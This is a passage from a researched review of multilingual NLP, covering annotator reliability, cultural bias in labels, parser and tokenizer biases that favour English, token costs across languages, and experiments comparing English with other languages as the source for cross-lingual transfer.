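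How carefully annotators work depends partly on how they are paid. Cui, Huang and Adel (2025), in *Bias in, Bias out*, point out that platforms usually pay by the task, which rewards speed over accuracy, and that annotators seldom have a way to report unclear instructions. Neither problem is specific to one language, but researchers with a small pool of workers are less free to reject careless ones.

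Language models have made annotators' diligence harder to check. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) gave the same five-minute survey about drones to 50 people on Prolific and 49 on Mechanical Turk in the summer of 2025. All of them lived in the United States and had approval rates above 98%. Xu and Malkin flagged people who had pasted in outside text in suspicious ways or who admitted using a language model. These were 8% of the Prolific group and 83.7% of the Mechanical Turk group. On Mechanical Turk, 40.8% of participants also had closely related internet addresses, which may mean they were working together.

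Xu and Malkin could not confirm who had used a language model, and writing survey answers is more tempting to automate than choosing between two texts. But the people they flagged seem to have been careless on multiple-choice questions too. Only 67.4% of them passed a simple reading check, compared with 90.9% of the rest. The leading chatbots answered that question correctly, so the flagged people may have clicked through it themselves without reading it. An English-language label from Mechanical Turk is therefore probably less trustworthy now than it was in 2022, and any advantage English had there may have shrunk or disappeared.

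For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowdworkers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed answers from language models in their data. The real number may be higher, because experienced researchers reported such answers more often and some of the less experienced ones may have missed them. Nine of the 155 said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey.

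Neither study compared languages, so we don't know whether annotators use language models more in Hausa than in English. But the consequences could be worse in Hausa. If an annotator asks a chatbot which of two Hausa answers is better, the label records the preference of a model trained mostly on English. The 2022 translation check would be less likely to catch this, because it looked for text copied from three translation programs, and a chatbot can word the same sentence in many ways.

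### Agreement between annotators

Agreement is easier to measure than accuracy because it doesn't require a correct answer. Researchers usually adjust it for luck. Cohen's kappa, a common measure for two annotators, is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the share of items on which they agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Krippendorff's alpha uses the same scale and can handle more annotators and missing answers.

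In *MENLO*, annotators agreed about as much in English as in other languages, though English annotators might be expected to agree more if they were generally better. Meta recruited native speakers from the region of each language variety, gave them a screening test and had one or two experts per language advise them. Average alpha was between 0.79 and 0.85 in every variety for which Meta reported it. Australian, British and Indian English scored 0.81 to 0.83, while Swahili and Gujarati scored highest, at 0.85. These differences are too small to rank the languages, but they give no sign of an English advantage among screened and trained annotators.

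*HelpSteer3-Preference* at first seems to contradict this, since its annotators had a kappa of 0.896 on general English tasks and 0.857 on tasks in other languages. But different companies supplied the two groups of annotators, and the prompts came from different sources. The difference may also come from how kappa is calculated. Annotators in the multilingual part gave more ratings near the middle of the scale, which raises the agreement expected by chance and lowers kappa even if annotators disagree no more. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that two annotators' ratings were about as far apart in both parts. Both kappa figures are also inflated, because the project discarded outlying ratings before calculating them.

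High agreement doesn't prove that labels are right. Cui and colleagues describe annotators who marked friendly phrases in African-American English as hateful because they didn't know the dialect. People who share the same ignorance will agree with one another, so a project that selects annotators for agreement may remove the one person who understood the phrase.

### Cultural fit

Cui and colleagues divide annotation bias into three kinds by its source. Instruction bias comes from the wording of the task. For example, asking whether a text is "positive", "negative" or "neutral" leaves no room for irony or politely indirect criticism. Annotator bias comes from annotators' beliefs and backgrounds. Contextual and cultural bias comes from designing a task as if categories such as "polite" or "offensive" meant the same everywhere. Cui and colleagues cite research on a gesture that means patience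 in Egypt, approval in Greece and confrontation in Italy, so even a diligent Italian annotator could consistently mislabel videos of Egyptian speakers.

Cui and colleagues' main example is hate speech. They describe a 2023 study in which researchers trained classifiers on American English data and applied them to posts translated from languages such as Korean and Arabic. Accuracy, measured by a score that combines missed cases and false alarms, fell by up to 42%, and the number of hateful posts the classifiers missed rose fourfold. Cui and colleagues blame annotation bias in the American data. That is probably only part of the cause, because translation can also make an insult less clear. They also note that people target different groups in different countries, so the American data may have lacked relevant examples, which more careful labelling wouldn't have supplied.

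*Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) found that culture was also an important factor in two general collections of safety judgements, neither of which was designed to study it. The paper also cites earlier findings that annotators' individual habits and moral values predict their safety labels better than broad demographic groups do, so hiring a few people from each country won't capture the full range of views.

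People who share a language can disagree just as sharply. *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026) had native Arabic speakers rate the cultural appropriateness of chatbot answers from 1 to 5. The researchers examined the 50 answers with the widest disagreement, each of which had received both a 1 and a 5. A few cases were simple mistakes. For instance, one annotator gave a 5 to an answer about the right age to let a daughter live with her boyfriend, while two others gave it a 1. But in almost all cases, the annotators at both extremes gave coherent reasons based on different ideas of what makes an answer appropriate. Because these were the most disputed answers in the dataset, they don't show how common such conflicts are.

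Better screening can't remove this kind of disagreement, and treating it as error can do harm. For example, Wang and colleagues propose a corrected loss for noisy labels, which takes an estimate of the error rate and enlarges the learned gap to compensate. In their tests on summaries of Reddit posts, with 40% of the labels reversed, the corrected loss raised the Llama model's win rate from 69.1% to 77.5%. They also prove that overestimating the error rate does no harm, but the proof assumes that competent readers never disagree.

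Suppose instead that 80% of readers prefer A and 20% prefer B, that 5% of the labels are wrong, and that a developer sets the correction for 23% because another language in the dataset has that error rate. A then gets 77% of the labels, the same share it would get if every reader preferred A and 23% of the labels were wrong. Training would therefore keep widening the gap between A and B without limit, as if no reader preferred B.

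## Formal analysis and controlled tests of modelling choices

*A Critical Analysis of Biased Parsers in Unsupervised Parsing* (Dyer, Melis and Blunsom, 2019), which Wu and colleagues cited for their second explanation, shows how a method can suit English by accident. Dyer and colleagues examined a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence, and showed that it favours the kind of structure common in English.

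### A parser that suits English

Linguists draw the structure of a sentence as a tree that groups words into phrases and phrases into larger phrases. English is mostly right-branching, meaning that the most deeply nested phrases tend to come towards the end of the sentence, as in (dogs (chase (small cats))). Japanese is mostly left-branching, so they tend to come towards the beginning.

The parser came from research on whether a language model learns grammar just by predicting the next word. Researchers took a number for each word from inside the model and treated it as the size of the grammatical boundary at that word. The parser turned these numbers into a tree, which the researchers compared with one drawn by linguists. A close match suggested that the model had learned grammar by itself.

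The parser cuts the sentence just before the word with the highest score, or just after it if that word comes first. It then repeats this on each piece until only single words are left. The rule doesn't refer to any language, but it has a bias that is already visible with three words, A, B and C, which can be ranked by score in six ways.

| Word with the highest score | Number of score orders | First cut | Tree |
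|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | After A | A (B C), right-branching |
| B | 2 | Before B | A (B C), right-branching |
| C | 2 | Before C | (A B) C, left-branching |

Given random scores, an unbiased parser would produce each tree half the time. This parser produces the right-branching tree in four of six cases, because a high score on either A or B leads to the same cut. The imbalance grows with sentence length. With four words, 10 of the 24 possible score orders give a fully right-branching tree and only 2 give a fully left-branching one.

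The parser also can't produce some trees, such as Dyer and colleagues' example ((some trees) ((grow branches) leftwards)). It cuts between "trees" and "grow" only if "grow" has the highest score in the sentence. But "grow" then also has the highest score in the second half, so the parser cuts it off on its own and never groups it with "branches".

| Words in the sentence | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
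|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible trees | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 14 | 42 |
| Trees the parser can produce | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 13 | 35 |

If a_n is the number of trees the parser can produce for n words, then a_1 = a_2 = 1, and for longer sentences

a_n = 2a_(n−1) + Σ a_(k−1) × a_(n−k), with k running from 3 to n − 1

The first term counts the trees in which the first or last word stands alone. The sum counts the trees that result when the highest score falls on a word k in between. The parser then groups the words before k and separates word k from the words after it. For six words, the formula gives 2 × 13 + 2 + 2 + 5 = 35. The published version starts the sum at k = 2, so it counts some trees twice and gives three trees for a three-word sentence, which has only two. For ten words, the parser can produce 2,327 of the 4,862 possible trees, or 48%.

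Dyer and colleagues ran the parser on English newspaper sentences of up to ten words, using scores from an LSTM, a common type of language model at the time. They measured F1, which combines the share of the parser's phrases that are correct with the share of correct phrases that it finds. With scores from the model's first layer, the parser reached 58.4 out of 100. Its mirror image, which cuts just after the highest-scoring word, reached 43.8 with the same model and sentences. On a standard test set with sentences of all lengths, the parser reached 43.7 and its mirror image 31.8.

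Bias accounts for only part of this gap. The model may also give higher scores to words that begin a phrase than to words that end one, which would make cutting before the word the better way to read the scores. With random scores, which remove this complication, the parser would be expected to reach 37.5 on the short sentences and its mirror image 31.6, while trees drawn uniformly from all possible trees would reach 33.7. The bias alone therefore adds almost four points in English, which researchers unaware of it would have credited to the language model.

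Dyer and colleagues object to this parser's bias towards English because researchers were using it to study how structure can be learned in any language. They would accept the bias in a tool meant only to parse English. They suggest scoring the gaps between words instead of the words, which would make every tree possible, but they note that ordinary language models have no obvious internal value to use for these scores.

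### Separating the parser from the model

Branching bias in such an experiment could come from the parser, the values extracted from the language model, or the model itself. Li, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *On the Branching Bias of Syntax Extracted from Pre-trained Language Models*, found a way to test each source separately. They reversed the word order of an English corpus to produce a left-branching language with the same words and content. A method without a branching bias should do equally well on both versions.

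To test a parser, the researchers gave it random scores. To test a type of internal value, they filled it with random numbers and used a parser they had already found to be unbiased. Finally, they trained language models on normal and reversed English and used unbiased tools to extract trees from the models. The table shows the F1 score on the normal language minus the score on the reversed version, so a positive number means a bias that suits the normal language.

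| What Li and colleagues tested | English | Chinese | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parser called MART | +10.70 | +10.39 | −8.12 |
| Parser called DIST | +0.03 | −0.48 | −0.07 |
| Attention to earlier words only | +7.27 | +4.12 | −3.90 |
| Attention to all words | −0.05 | +0.08 | +0.05 |
| GPT-2 language model | −2.24 | – | – |
| LSTM language model | +2.50 | – | – |
| BERT language model | −0.30 | – | – |

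MART's advantage in English becomes a handicap in German, because the German sentences lean towards left-branching. With random scores, MART reached 26.1 in English and the unbiased DIST reached 18.3. In German, MART reached 9.0 and DIST 17.0. A team that compared the two on English alone could easily have chosen MART, which is much worse for German.

Attention lets a model draw on other words as it processes each one. In GPT-2 and most chatbots, a word can draw only on the words before it. Li and colleagues suggest that attention is then spread more thinly as the sentence goes on, which gives early words higher values and leads the parser to cut there first. The trained models had much smaller gaps than the worst tools, and part of those smaller gaps was probably noise, since GPT-2's score varied by about 1.5 points between training runs. Most of the large biases therefore came from the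 tools that researchers used to examine the models.

An accidental bias can also work against English. In *Neural Generative Rhetorical Structure Parsing*, Mabona, Rimell and colleagues (2019) built a parser for the structure of whole documents and found that a standard search method produced too many left-branching trees. They confirmed the cause by running the search with a scoring model that did not favour any tree. English documents tend to be right-branching, so the bias hurt their results, and correcting it raised accuracy by 6.8 points on one measure and 2.9 on another. Researchers who work on English have much more reason to look for a bias that lowers their scores than for one that raises them, so biases that suit English are more likely to persist.

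Dyer and colleagues' analysis of a parser proves that a method can favour English without anyone intending it. It doesn't show that such a bias explains why English reward models transfer well, because no aligned chatbot uses that parser and reward models don't build trees. To explain the transfer, the bias would have to be in something today's models use, such as the tokenizer or the network that processes the tokens.

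### A rule about letters

Many tokenizers work in two steps. A fixed rule first cuts the text into words. The tokenizer then builds tokens within each word by joining neighbouring pieces that often appeared together in its training text. It never joins pieces across a cut, so the second step cannot repair a bad cut from the first.

Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters*, traced a large disparity between languages to the cutting rule. The rule in OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, treats a word as an unbroken run of letters. This works well for English, but in Nepali, Hindi, Tamil and many other languages of South and Southeast Asia, most vowels are written as signs attached to a consonant. Unicode, the standard that assigns a code to every character, classes many of these signs as marks rather than letters, so the rule cuts the word at each one. For example, it cuts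 *nepālī* ("Nepali"), which has three consonants and three vowel signs in its own script, into six pieces.

Regmi and colleagues trained two tokenizers on the same text. The tokenizers differed only in whether the rule accepted marks as part of a word. Accepting marks reduced the number of tokens per Nepali word from 4.78 to 1.58. It also increased the number of tokens needed for English by 2.1%, because whole Nepali words now took up some of the limited vocabulary.

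The researchers at first blamed a shortage of Nepali text, but adding more had no effect. When they later varied the Nepali share of the tokenizer's training text from 5% to 95%, the number of tokens per Nepali word changed by 33.9% with the corrected rule but by only 1.7% with the letters-only rule. This case shows why the two explanations for English's advantage are hard to tell apart, since a problem caused by a rule that suits English looked like a lack of data.

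The rule affected all 17 of the languages with this kind of script that Regmi and colleagues checked, but not languages written in Latin, Cyrillic, Korean or Chinese characters. OpenAI corrected it in GPT-4o's tokenizer, but many other developers still use it. Among 1,345 popular text-generation models on Hugging Face, 63.3% had a letters-only rule, and these accounted for 72.5% of downloads. Qwen2.5 also uses the rule, which helps explain its high tokenization premium for Bengali.

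The effect on model quality is less certain. Regmi and colleagues trained a small model with each tokenizer and measured how well it predicted unseen Nepali text. With the same amount of computation, the corrected tokenizer reduced the prediction error by 4.4%, mostly because it fit more text into the same number of tokens. A third model, trained on the same text with the letters-only tokenizer, used 59% more computation and came within 0.7% of the error of the model with the corrected tokenizer. Regmi and colleagues ran each condition only once, so a difference that small could be due to chance. They also work for a company that has released its own Nepali–English tokenizer.

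Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026), in *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, ran a much larger experiment that seems to contradict them. One comparison replaced GPT-4o's cutting rule with GPT-2's and found no measurable difference in average performance across 31 languages. But only four of those languages (Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Thai) use scripts that GPT-2's rule breaks up, so the average could hide a loss in those four.

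### Training tokenizers on other languages

Meister and colleagues trained 123 language models with 54 tokenizers. In the main comparison, they changed only the tokenizer. They measured performance in bits per byte, the amount of information a model needs to reproduce each byte of a text, so lower is better. *TokSuite* (2025), an earlier collection of models also designed to isolate the tokenizer's effect, covered only a handful of languages.

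Researchers changed one design choice at a time in 25 comparisons. The most harmful change was building the tokenizer from English text alone, which raised average bits per byte by 0.039. Leaving a language out of the tokenizer's training text made the model worse at that language in all 31 cases. Replacing a tokenizer built from six high-resource languages with one built from all 31 improved results in 30 languages, and the change in English was too small to distinguish from random variation. A developer who tests only in English would therefore see no reason to make a change that helps nearly every other language.

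Giving low-resource languages a larger share of the tokenizer's training text made results worse. Tamil had the least text in the models' training data, so one experiment gave it the largest share of the tokenizer's. Tamil's score rose by 0.267 bits per byte, the largest deterioration of any language. Meister and colleagues suspect that the tokenizer gained many Tamil tokens that the model then saw too rarely to learn. The harm was about half as large when they trained the model on a larger collection of text without repeating any of it, which fits this explanation. A fairer tokenizer may therefore do little for a language unless the model also trains on more text in that language.

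These models had 1.27 billion parameters, far fewer than a modern chatbot has, and most of the evidence concerns predicting text. The experiment doesn't show how much a better tokenizer would improve a reward model's judgements.

### What extra tokens cost

The effect on users' bills is easier to calculate. *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) compares the cost of running a chat service in English and in 18 African languages, counting Bambara once for each of its two scripts. Suppose the service handles a million requests a month, each 1,000 words long, and gives answers of the same length. The table uses GPT-5's tokenizer and Somide's assumed prices of $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens.

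| | English | Amharic |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per word | 1.22 | 8.97 |
| Tokens in each request, and again in each answer | 1,220 | 8,970 |
| Cost of one request and answer | 1.5 cents | 11.2 cents |
| Cost per year | $183,000 | $1,345,000 |
| Words that fit in a context window of 128,000 tokens | 105,000 | 14,300 |

The Amharic service costs 7.36 times as much. Since a model produces its answers one token at a time, users would also wait about seven times as long for the same number of words. This ratio is the extra cost per word, though Somide treats it as the extra cost of expressing the same meaning. One Amharic word often expresses what takes several words in English, so an Amharic translation usually has fewer words than the English original, and the ratio for the same meaning is probably lower.

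Much of the difference depends on the developer. Amharic needs 2.47 times as many tokens per word as English with Google's Gemma 4 tokenizer. If GPT-5 had that ratio and nothing else changed, the Amharic service would cost about $450,000 a year. Meta reduced the average ratio for the study's two Ethiopic-script languages from 9.26 with Llama 3.1 to 3.24 with Llama 4. Bambara speakers who write in the N'Ko script have gained much less, since most of the tokenizers still had a ratio of almost 9 for that script.

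European languages have smaller gaps. Ovcharov (2026), in *The Tokenizer Tax Across 24 European Languages*, found that six tokenizers averaged 1.23 tokens per word for English, 1.46 for Spanish, 2.66 for Ukrainian and 3.09 for Greek. Longer words explain only part of this. Bulgarian, like Ukrainian, is a Slavic language written in Cyrillic, but it needed only 2.33. The Greek figure ranged from 2.29 to 5.73 depending on the tokenizer.

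Training a model also costs more as the number of tokens rises. *The Token Tax* (2025) estimates that a language that needs twice as many tokens costs four times as much to train on. This estimate is close to a worst case because it assumes that all the computation grows with the square of the text's length. Only the computation for attention grows that way, and developers usually limit it by training on passages of a fixed length.

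Somide found no correlation between the token ratio and GPT-4o's accuracy on three tests in 15 African languages. Amharic had by far the highest ratio and an average accuracy of 59%, while Wolof had one of the lowest ratios and an accuracy of 37%. GPT-4o probably did worse in Wolof because it was trained on very little Wolof text. Fifteen languages are too few to rule out a modest effect, but the amount of training text seems to matter more for accuracy than the number of tokens.

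Heavy splitting may still make a model more fragile. A tokenizer always splits a given text in the same way, although many other splits are possible. Models usually handle alternative splits of English text well. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) tested this in 27 languages and found that models handled alternative splits less well in the languages that their tokenizers split into more pieces. Further training on English examples alone partly corrected this weakness in other languages.

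### Artificial languages with different word orders

Apart from the tokenizer, the network itself might be better suited to English word order than to others. This is hard to test with real languages because they differ in many ways at once. Japanese, for example, differs from English in script, vocabulary and available text as well as word order. Researchers therefore invent languages that differ only in word order.

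Arzt, Hanbury and Blevins (2026), in *Left-Branching Transformers Excel at Right-Branching Languages*, created 192 artificial languages with the same made-up words and underlying sentence structures. The languages cover all six possible orders of subject, verb and object, including subject-verb-object (SVO), as in English, and subject-object-verb (SOV), as in Japanese. The researchers combined each order with five two-way choices, such as whether an adjective comes before or after its noun, which gives 6 × 2⁵ = 192. For each language, they trained small models with the design of GPT-2, which is a transformer, like almost all current language models.

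Left-branching languages were easier for the models to predict, which is the opposite of what a built-in preference for English would produce. The strongest effect came from relative clauses, such as "that she baked" in "the cake that she baked". The models predicted text better when the clause came before the noun, although it comes after the noun in most real languages. The ranking of the basic word orders was unstable. SOV was the easiest with 5 MB of training text, and SVO was the hardest with 10 MB.

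Arzt and colleagues then examined an existing set of models, each trained on a single real language. The models came in four sizes, with the amount of training text adjusted so that every language had roughly the same content. The table gives the typical number of bits a model needed per character of the English version of the test sentences, where lower is better.

| Basic word order | 5 MB of text | 10 MB | 100 MB | 1 GB |
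|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVO, like English (32 languages) | 2.13 | 2.00 | 1.55 | 1.32 |
| SOV, like Japanese (22 languages) | 2.13 | 2.02 | 1.64 | 1.45 |

The two groups needed about the same number of bits at first, but by 1 GB the SOV languages needed about 10% more. The gap still grew when the researchers allowed for complex word forms and each language's resources. It also grew, though less, when they compared only languages with alphabets. Arzt and colleagues conclude that the SVO advantage comes from the data, since the same design did better with the opposite word order in the artificial languages. They suspect that well-resourced languages, most of which are SVO, have cleaner text.

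Results from BLOOM, a model that covers 46 languages, support their view. Most of BLOOM's SVO languages are African languages with very little training text, and the SVO advantage disappears. Its smallest version needed 3.62 bits per character for the typical SVO language and 2.59 for the typical SOV one.

This is good evidence against a simple built-in preference for English word order. The case for cleaner text is weaker, because Arzt and colleagues had only a rough measure of text quality. Their test sentences were also translations, mostly from English, and may have kept some of the original word order. The real-language models all used the same training settings, which could produce a similar gap if they happen to suit English.

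Other studies of artificial languages also give little reason to think that transformers are built for English. *Which Word Orders Facilitate Length Generalization in LMs?* (2025) trained three kinds of network on 96 artificial languages and tested them on sentences longer than those in training. Performance tracked how common each word order is in the world's languages more closely for the older, recurrent networks than for transformers. Xu, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Learn Typologically Implausible Languages?*, changed natural text to follow combinations of word order that real languages tend to avoid. Models often learned these versions more slowly but ended up performing about as well on some measures. A preference for orders that are common worldwide would help Japanese as much as English, since SOV, the basic order of Japanese, is the most common.

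### English inside the model

A model trained mostly on English might also process other languages as if they were English. A transformer passes text through a stack of layers, and only the last is used to produce the next word. Researchers can estimate what happens earlier with a method called the logit lens, which treats a middle layer as if it were the last and reads off the words it would produce.

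*LinguaMap* (2026) summarises several studies that found signs of English in the middle layers of models such as Llama 2, even when neither the question nor the answer was in English. If Turkish questions pass through internal states that English questions also use, then training on English labels would also change how the model handles Turkish. This could help to explain why English works well as a source language, and Hong and colleagues propose a similar explanation for reward models. English's advantage would then come from the pretraining text and would not require better annotators.

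The signs of English in a model's internal states depend heavily on the method used to look for them. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) applied three methods to the same internal states. The first two were the logit lens and the tuned lens, which first corrects for middle layers storing information differently from the last one. The third compares an internal state with the states that text in each language typically produces and picks the closest match, without using output words.

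On questions in languages other than English, the logit lens found far more English than the tuned lens or the comparison of internal states did. In Llama 3.1, it gave a strong English signal in layers where the comparison of internal states already favoured the language of the question. It is not clear which result is right, because a state can be easy to turn into an English word without resembling the states that English text produces. Researchers train the tuned lens to predict the last layer, which may bias its results towards the language of the final answer.

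Differences between models are easier to interpret, because the method stays the same. Bayazit and colleagues asked three models to translate single words between languages other than English, such as Turkish and French. Partway through processing, Llama 2 often gave a high probability to the English word. The effect was weaker in Aya 23 and weaker still in Apertus, both of which handle more languages well. This suggests that English-like processing comes from English-heavy training and is not a fixed feature of transformers. But the three models also differ in their tokenizers and training methods, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

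*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. It cut this reasoning short at different points in 11 languages to test when a model could already give the right answer. Models could often do so early in high-resource languages, but less often in low-resource ones. Their internal predictions developed in much the same way in every language, including English, which the paper interprets as a sign of English-centred reasoning. The same result could also mean that the models reason in a way that belongs to no particular language, and that English is only the researchers' point of comparison.

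*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) tried to separate the effect of the tokenizer from that of the amount of text. It measured, in 30 languages, a pattern of internal activity linked to a model's role as an assistant. The pattern was stronger in languages with a larger share of Common Crawl, even after accounting for the number of tokens each language needs per character. In the 26 languages that put spaces between words, the number of tokens had no clear effect on the pattern's strength after accounting for the share of web text. These correlations suggest that the amount of pretraining text matters in its own right, though languages with a lot of web text also differ from the rest in many other ways.

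## Experiments on which language is best to train on

If English is the best source language, a model trained on labeled English examples should outperform copies trained on the same examples in German, Russian or Thai. Researchers have tested this mostly on tasks with right answers, which a program can score without an LLM judge.

Turc, Lee and colleagues (2021) point out in *Revisiting the Primacy of English in Zero-shot Cross-lingual Transfer* that English had become the standard source language without any systematic comparison. XTREME, a popular collection of multilingual tests, had even removed the non-English training data from tasks that included it. The Google researchers compared source languages on two of the company's models, mBERT and mT5, which each cover more than 100 languages. Both models are far smaller than today's chatbots, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.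 But researchers still cite them as a reason not to default to English, for example in *Model-Based Ranking of Source Languages for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025).

### Measuring transfer

Turc and colleagues measure how much of the target language's own score a source language can recover. For a source language S and a target language T, the relative zero-shot ability is

Z(S → T) = (score on T after training on S) / (score on T after training on T)

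When mT5 was trained on English, its score on a Thai reasoning test was 94.3% of the score it reached when trained on Thai. When it was trained on Russian, the figure was 99.0%, or 4.7 percentage points higher. For example, if the Thai-trained model got 70% of the answers right, the English-trained one would have got 66.0% right and the Russian-trained one 69.3%.

Dividing by the target's own score keeps a source from looking bad just because its targets are hard. It also helps with a problem that *Are Multilingual Models Actually Improving?* (2026) describes. Across twenty models, accuracy in the source and target languages rose together, so a higher Thai score after English training may only mean that the model is better overall.

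A high Z doesn't guarantee good performance, since 99% of a poor score is still poor. Bad Thai training data would also lower the denominator and make every other source look better. This wouldn't change how the other sources rank for Thai, because they all share that denominator.

### German and Russian against English

The Thai test comes from XNLI, a natural language inference dataset in 15 languages. The model must classify whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The training examples were written in English and machine-translated into the other 14 languages, while people translated the test questions.

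The table shows how far some of the other sources were ahead of English or behind it, averaged over all 15 target languages.

| Source language | Advantage over English, mBERT | Advantage over English, mT5 |
|---|---|---|
| German | +2.0 | +2.2 |
| Russian | +1.6 | +2.5 |
| Spanish | +1.8 | +1.4 |
| Bulgarian | +0.6 | +3.0 |
| Chinese | −0.1 | +2.8 |
| French | +1.5 | −0.3 |
| Swahili | −2.9 | +0.5 |
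| Urdu | −11.4 | −0.7 |

With mT5, German and Russian each beat English for every target language except English itself. German also beat English in a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, by 1.3 points with mBERT and 1.0 with mT5. Turc and colleagues suggest that a language is better to train on when the model has learned it better in pretraining, which would explain why the gap for Urdu is much smaller with mT5.

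All the training sets carry the same labels, so better annotators can't give English an advantage here. English lost its lead, as it should if it usually does well because of its annotators. If it usually does well because the methods suit English, it should have kept at least some of that lead. But English was also the only source language whose training text was not a translation.

### The effect of translation

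Turc and colleagues considered whether machine translations could be better training material than the original because their errors helped by accident, for instance by making it harder for the model to memorise its training examples. To check, they took XNLI's test questions, which were available in human translation, and made their own machine translations of them. They trained models on each version and tested them on a separate set of questions.

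German beat English by 1.2 points with the human translations and by 0.6 with the machine translations. For Russian, the figures were 0.6 and 0.7, and for Spanish 1.5 and 1.4. Since human translations worked about as well as machine translations, Turc and colleagues conclude that quirks of machine translation don't explain why English did worse.

This control can't rule out an effect of translation in general, because both versions were translations. *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning* (Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre, 2020) had already reported such an effect. Its experiments used XNLI's English training examples, translated into Spanish or Finnish and back into English. The training language was still English, but average accuracy across the 15 languages rose from 81.0% to 83.1% with Spanish and to 83.2% with Finnish. This gain is about as large as the advantage Turc and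 colleagues found for German and Russian, though the two teams used different models and measures.

Artetxe and colleagues trace the effect to words that the two sentences of an example share. Translators and translation programs handled each sentence separately, so a word that appears in both may be translated differently. If both English sentences mention "kids", a Spanish translator might write *niños* in one and *chicos* in the other. Models tend to use shared words as a shortcut, predicting that similar sentences imply each other. This shortcut works less well on translated test questions, and training on translated examples makes models rely on it less.

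A set of English stress tests supports this account. After training on English that had been translated into Finnish and back, one model's accuracy rose from 67.3% to 76.7% on questions with misleading shared words. But it fell from 78.4% to 60.6% on questions that depend on opposites, such as "hot" and "cold", so the translated data didn't make the model better at inference overall.

The gain also nearly disappeared on a test originally written in Spanish, where a model trained on the original English scored 81.0% and those trained on translated data scored between 80.8% and 81.4%. Translated tests can therefore make original English look like a worse source than it is. With mT5, 12 of the 14 translated sources, including Swahili, beat English on XNLI, which suggests that something they shared, most obviously translation, was helping.

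Translation can't easily explain the differences among the other languages, though. The German and French training sets were both translated from the same English examples, but mT5 scored 2.5 points higher when trained on German than on French. To compare German with English fairly, Turc and colleagues would have needed to include English that had been translated into another language and back.

### An exception in question answering

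English did better when Turc and colleagues tested question answering, in which a model finds the answer to a question in a passage. They translated 80,000 English training questions into German and Russian and measured F1, which gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one. The table shows the average F1 over eight target languages other than English, German and Russian.

| Model | F1 after training on English | Change with German | Change with Russian |
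|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 55.6 | +0.5 | +2.8 |
| mT5 | 65.1 | −3.0 | −4.2 |
| mT5, trained briefly on evenly sampled languages | 58.9 | +0.5 | +1.6 |

One possible reason for the mT5 result is that the test contains English. In the Greek version, 9.4% of the answers are written entirely in Latin letters, such as "Lady Gaga", and scores fell most on Greek when German or Russian replaced English as the training language. mT5 generates its answer word by word, while mBERT selects a span of the passage. Turc and colleagues suggest that this makes mT5 more sensitive to such quirks, because it sometimes translates an answer by mistake.

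English kept its lead over German and Russian when the English training data were also translated. Turc and colleagues translated Finnish questions into English, German and Russian, and English beat German by 4.8 points and Russian by 10.2 on other target languages. When they started from Arabic questions, English again beat both, but the original Arabic beat its English translation by 9.6 points. So English wasn't always the best source for question answering, even for mT5.

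The result for the briefly trained version of mT5 suggests that pretraining is one cause of English's lead. The published mT5 was pretrained on about a trillion tokens, with more text from high-resource languages. Turc and colleagues pretrained the other version on 32 billion tokens and sampled all 101 languages equally, which cut English to about 1% of the text, and English no longer had a lead with that version.

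This version had shorter training and a more even mix than the original, so either change could be the cause. Turc and colleagues also tried short training with the original mix. Its results for each source would have helped to separate the two causes, but the paper reports only that it transferred much worse to low-resource languages. The even mix is a plausible cause, but the experiment doesn't establish it.

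### A case where English had more labels

Ni, Moon and colleagues at IBM (2020), in *Cross-Lingual Relation Extraction with Transformers*, found that English was the best source language for relation extraction, using data that people had labelled in each language. Relation extraction means working out how two things mentioned in a sentence are connected, for example that New York City is part of the United States. Ni and colleagues used almost the same measure as Turc and colleagues, but left out each source language's score on itself.

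In a dataset covering six languages, training on English recovered an average of 83% of the scores achieved by training on each of the other languages itself. Spanish also recovered 83%, Portuguese 82%, Italian and Japanese 76%, and German 70%. But English had 1,137 training documents, while the others had between 280 and 451. Spanish matched English with 40% as many documents, so it might have been the better source given equal amounts of data. This result fits the "more annotators" explanation well, because English had more labels, but each label wasn't clearly more useful.

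In a smaller dataset covering English, Chinese and Arabic, training on English recovered 77% on average and training on Chinese only 54%. Chinese had slightly more training documents, so the amount of data doesn't explain the gap. Almost all of it came from Arabic, where training on English recovered 68% and training on Chinese 29%. Each source language had only two targets, so one difficult pair can decide the ranking.

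Ni and colleagues also noticed that English worked best for languages that share its basic word order. It recovered 86% to 89% of the score for Spanish, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese, but about 70% for Arabic and Japanese. A test with mostly European target languages could therefore make English look like a better source than it is for the world's languages as a whole.

### Larger models

Ye, Tao and Kong (2023), in *Language Versatilists vs. Specialists*, repeated the XNLI comparison with larger models, of up to 32.5 billion parameters, from the BLOOM, Pythia and LLaMA families. They trained each model on 9,000 examples in one language at a time and counted how many of the other 14 languages worked better than English as the training language. In all three families, this number tended to rise with model size.

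This was true even of LLaMA, although about 99% of its pretraining text was in English. A model's main language is therefore not necessarily the best one to train it on. But the training sets were again translated from English, so English had the same disadvantage as in the earlier experiments.

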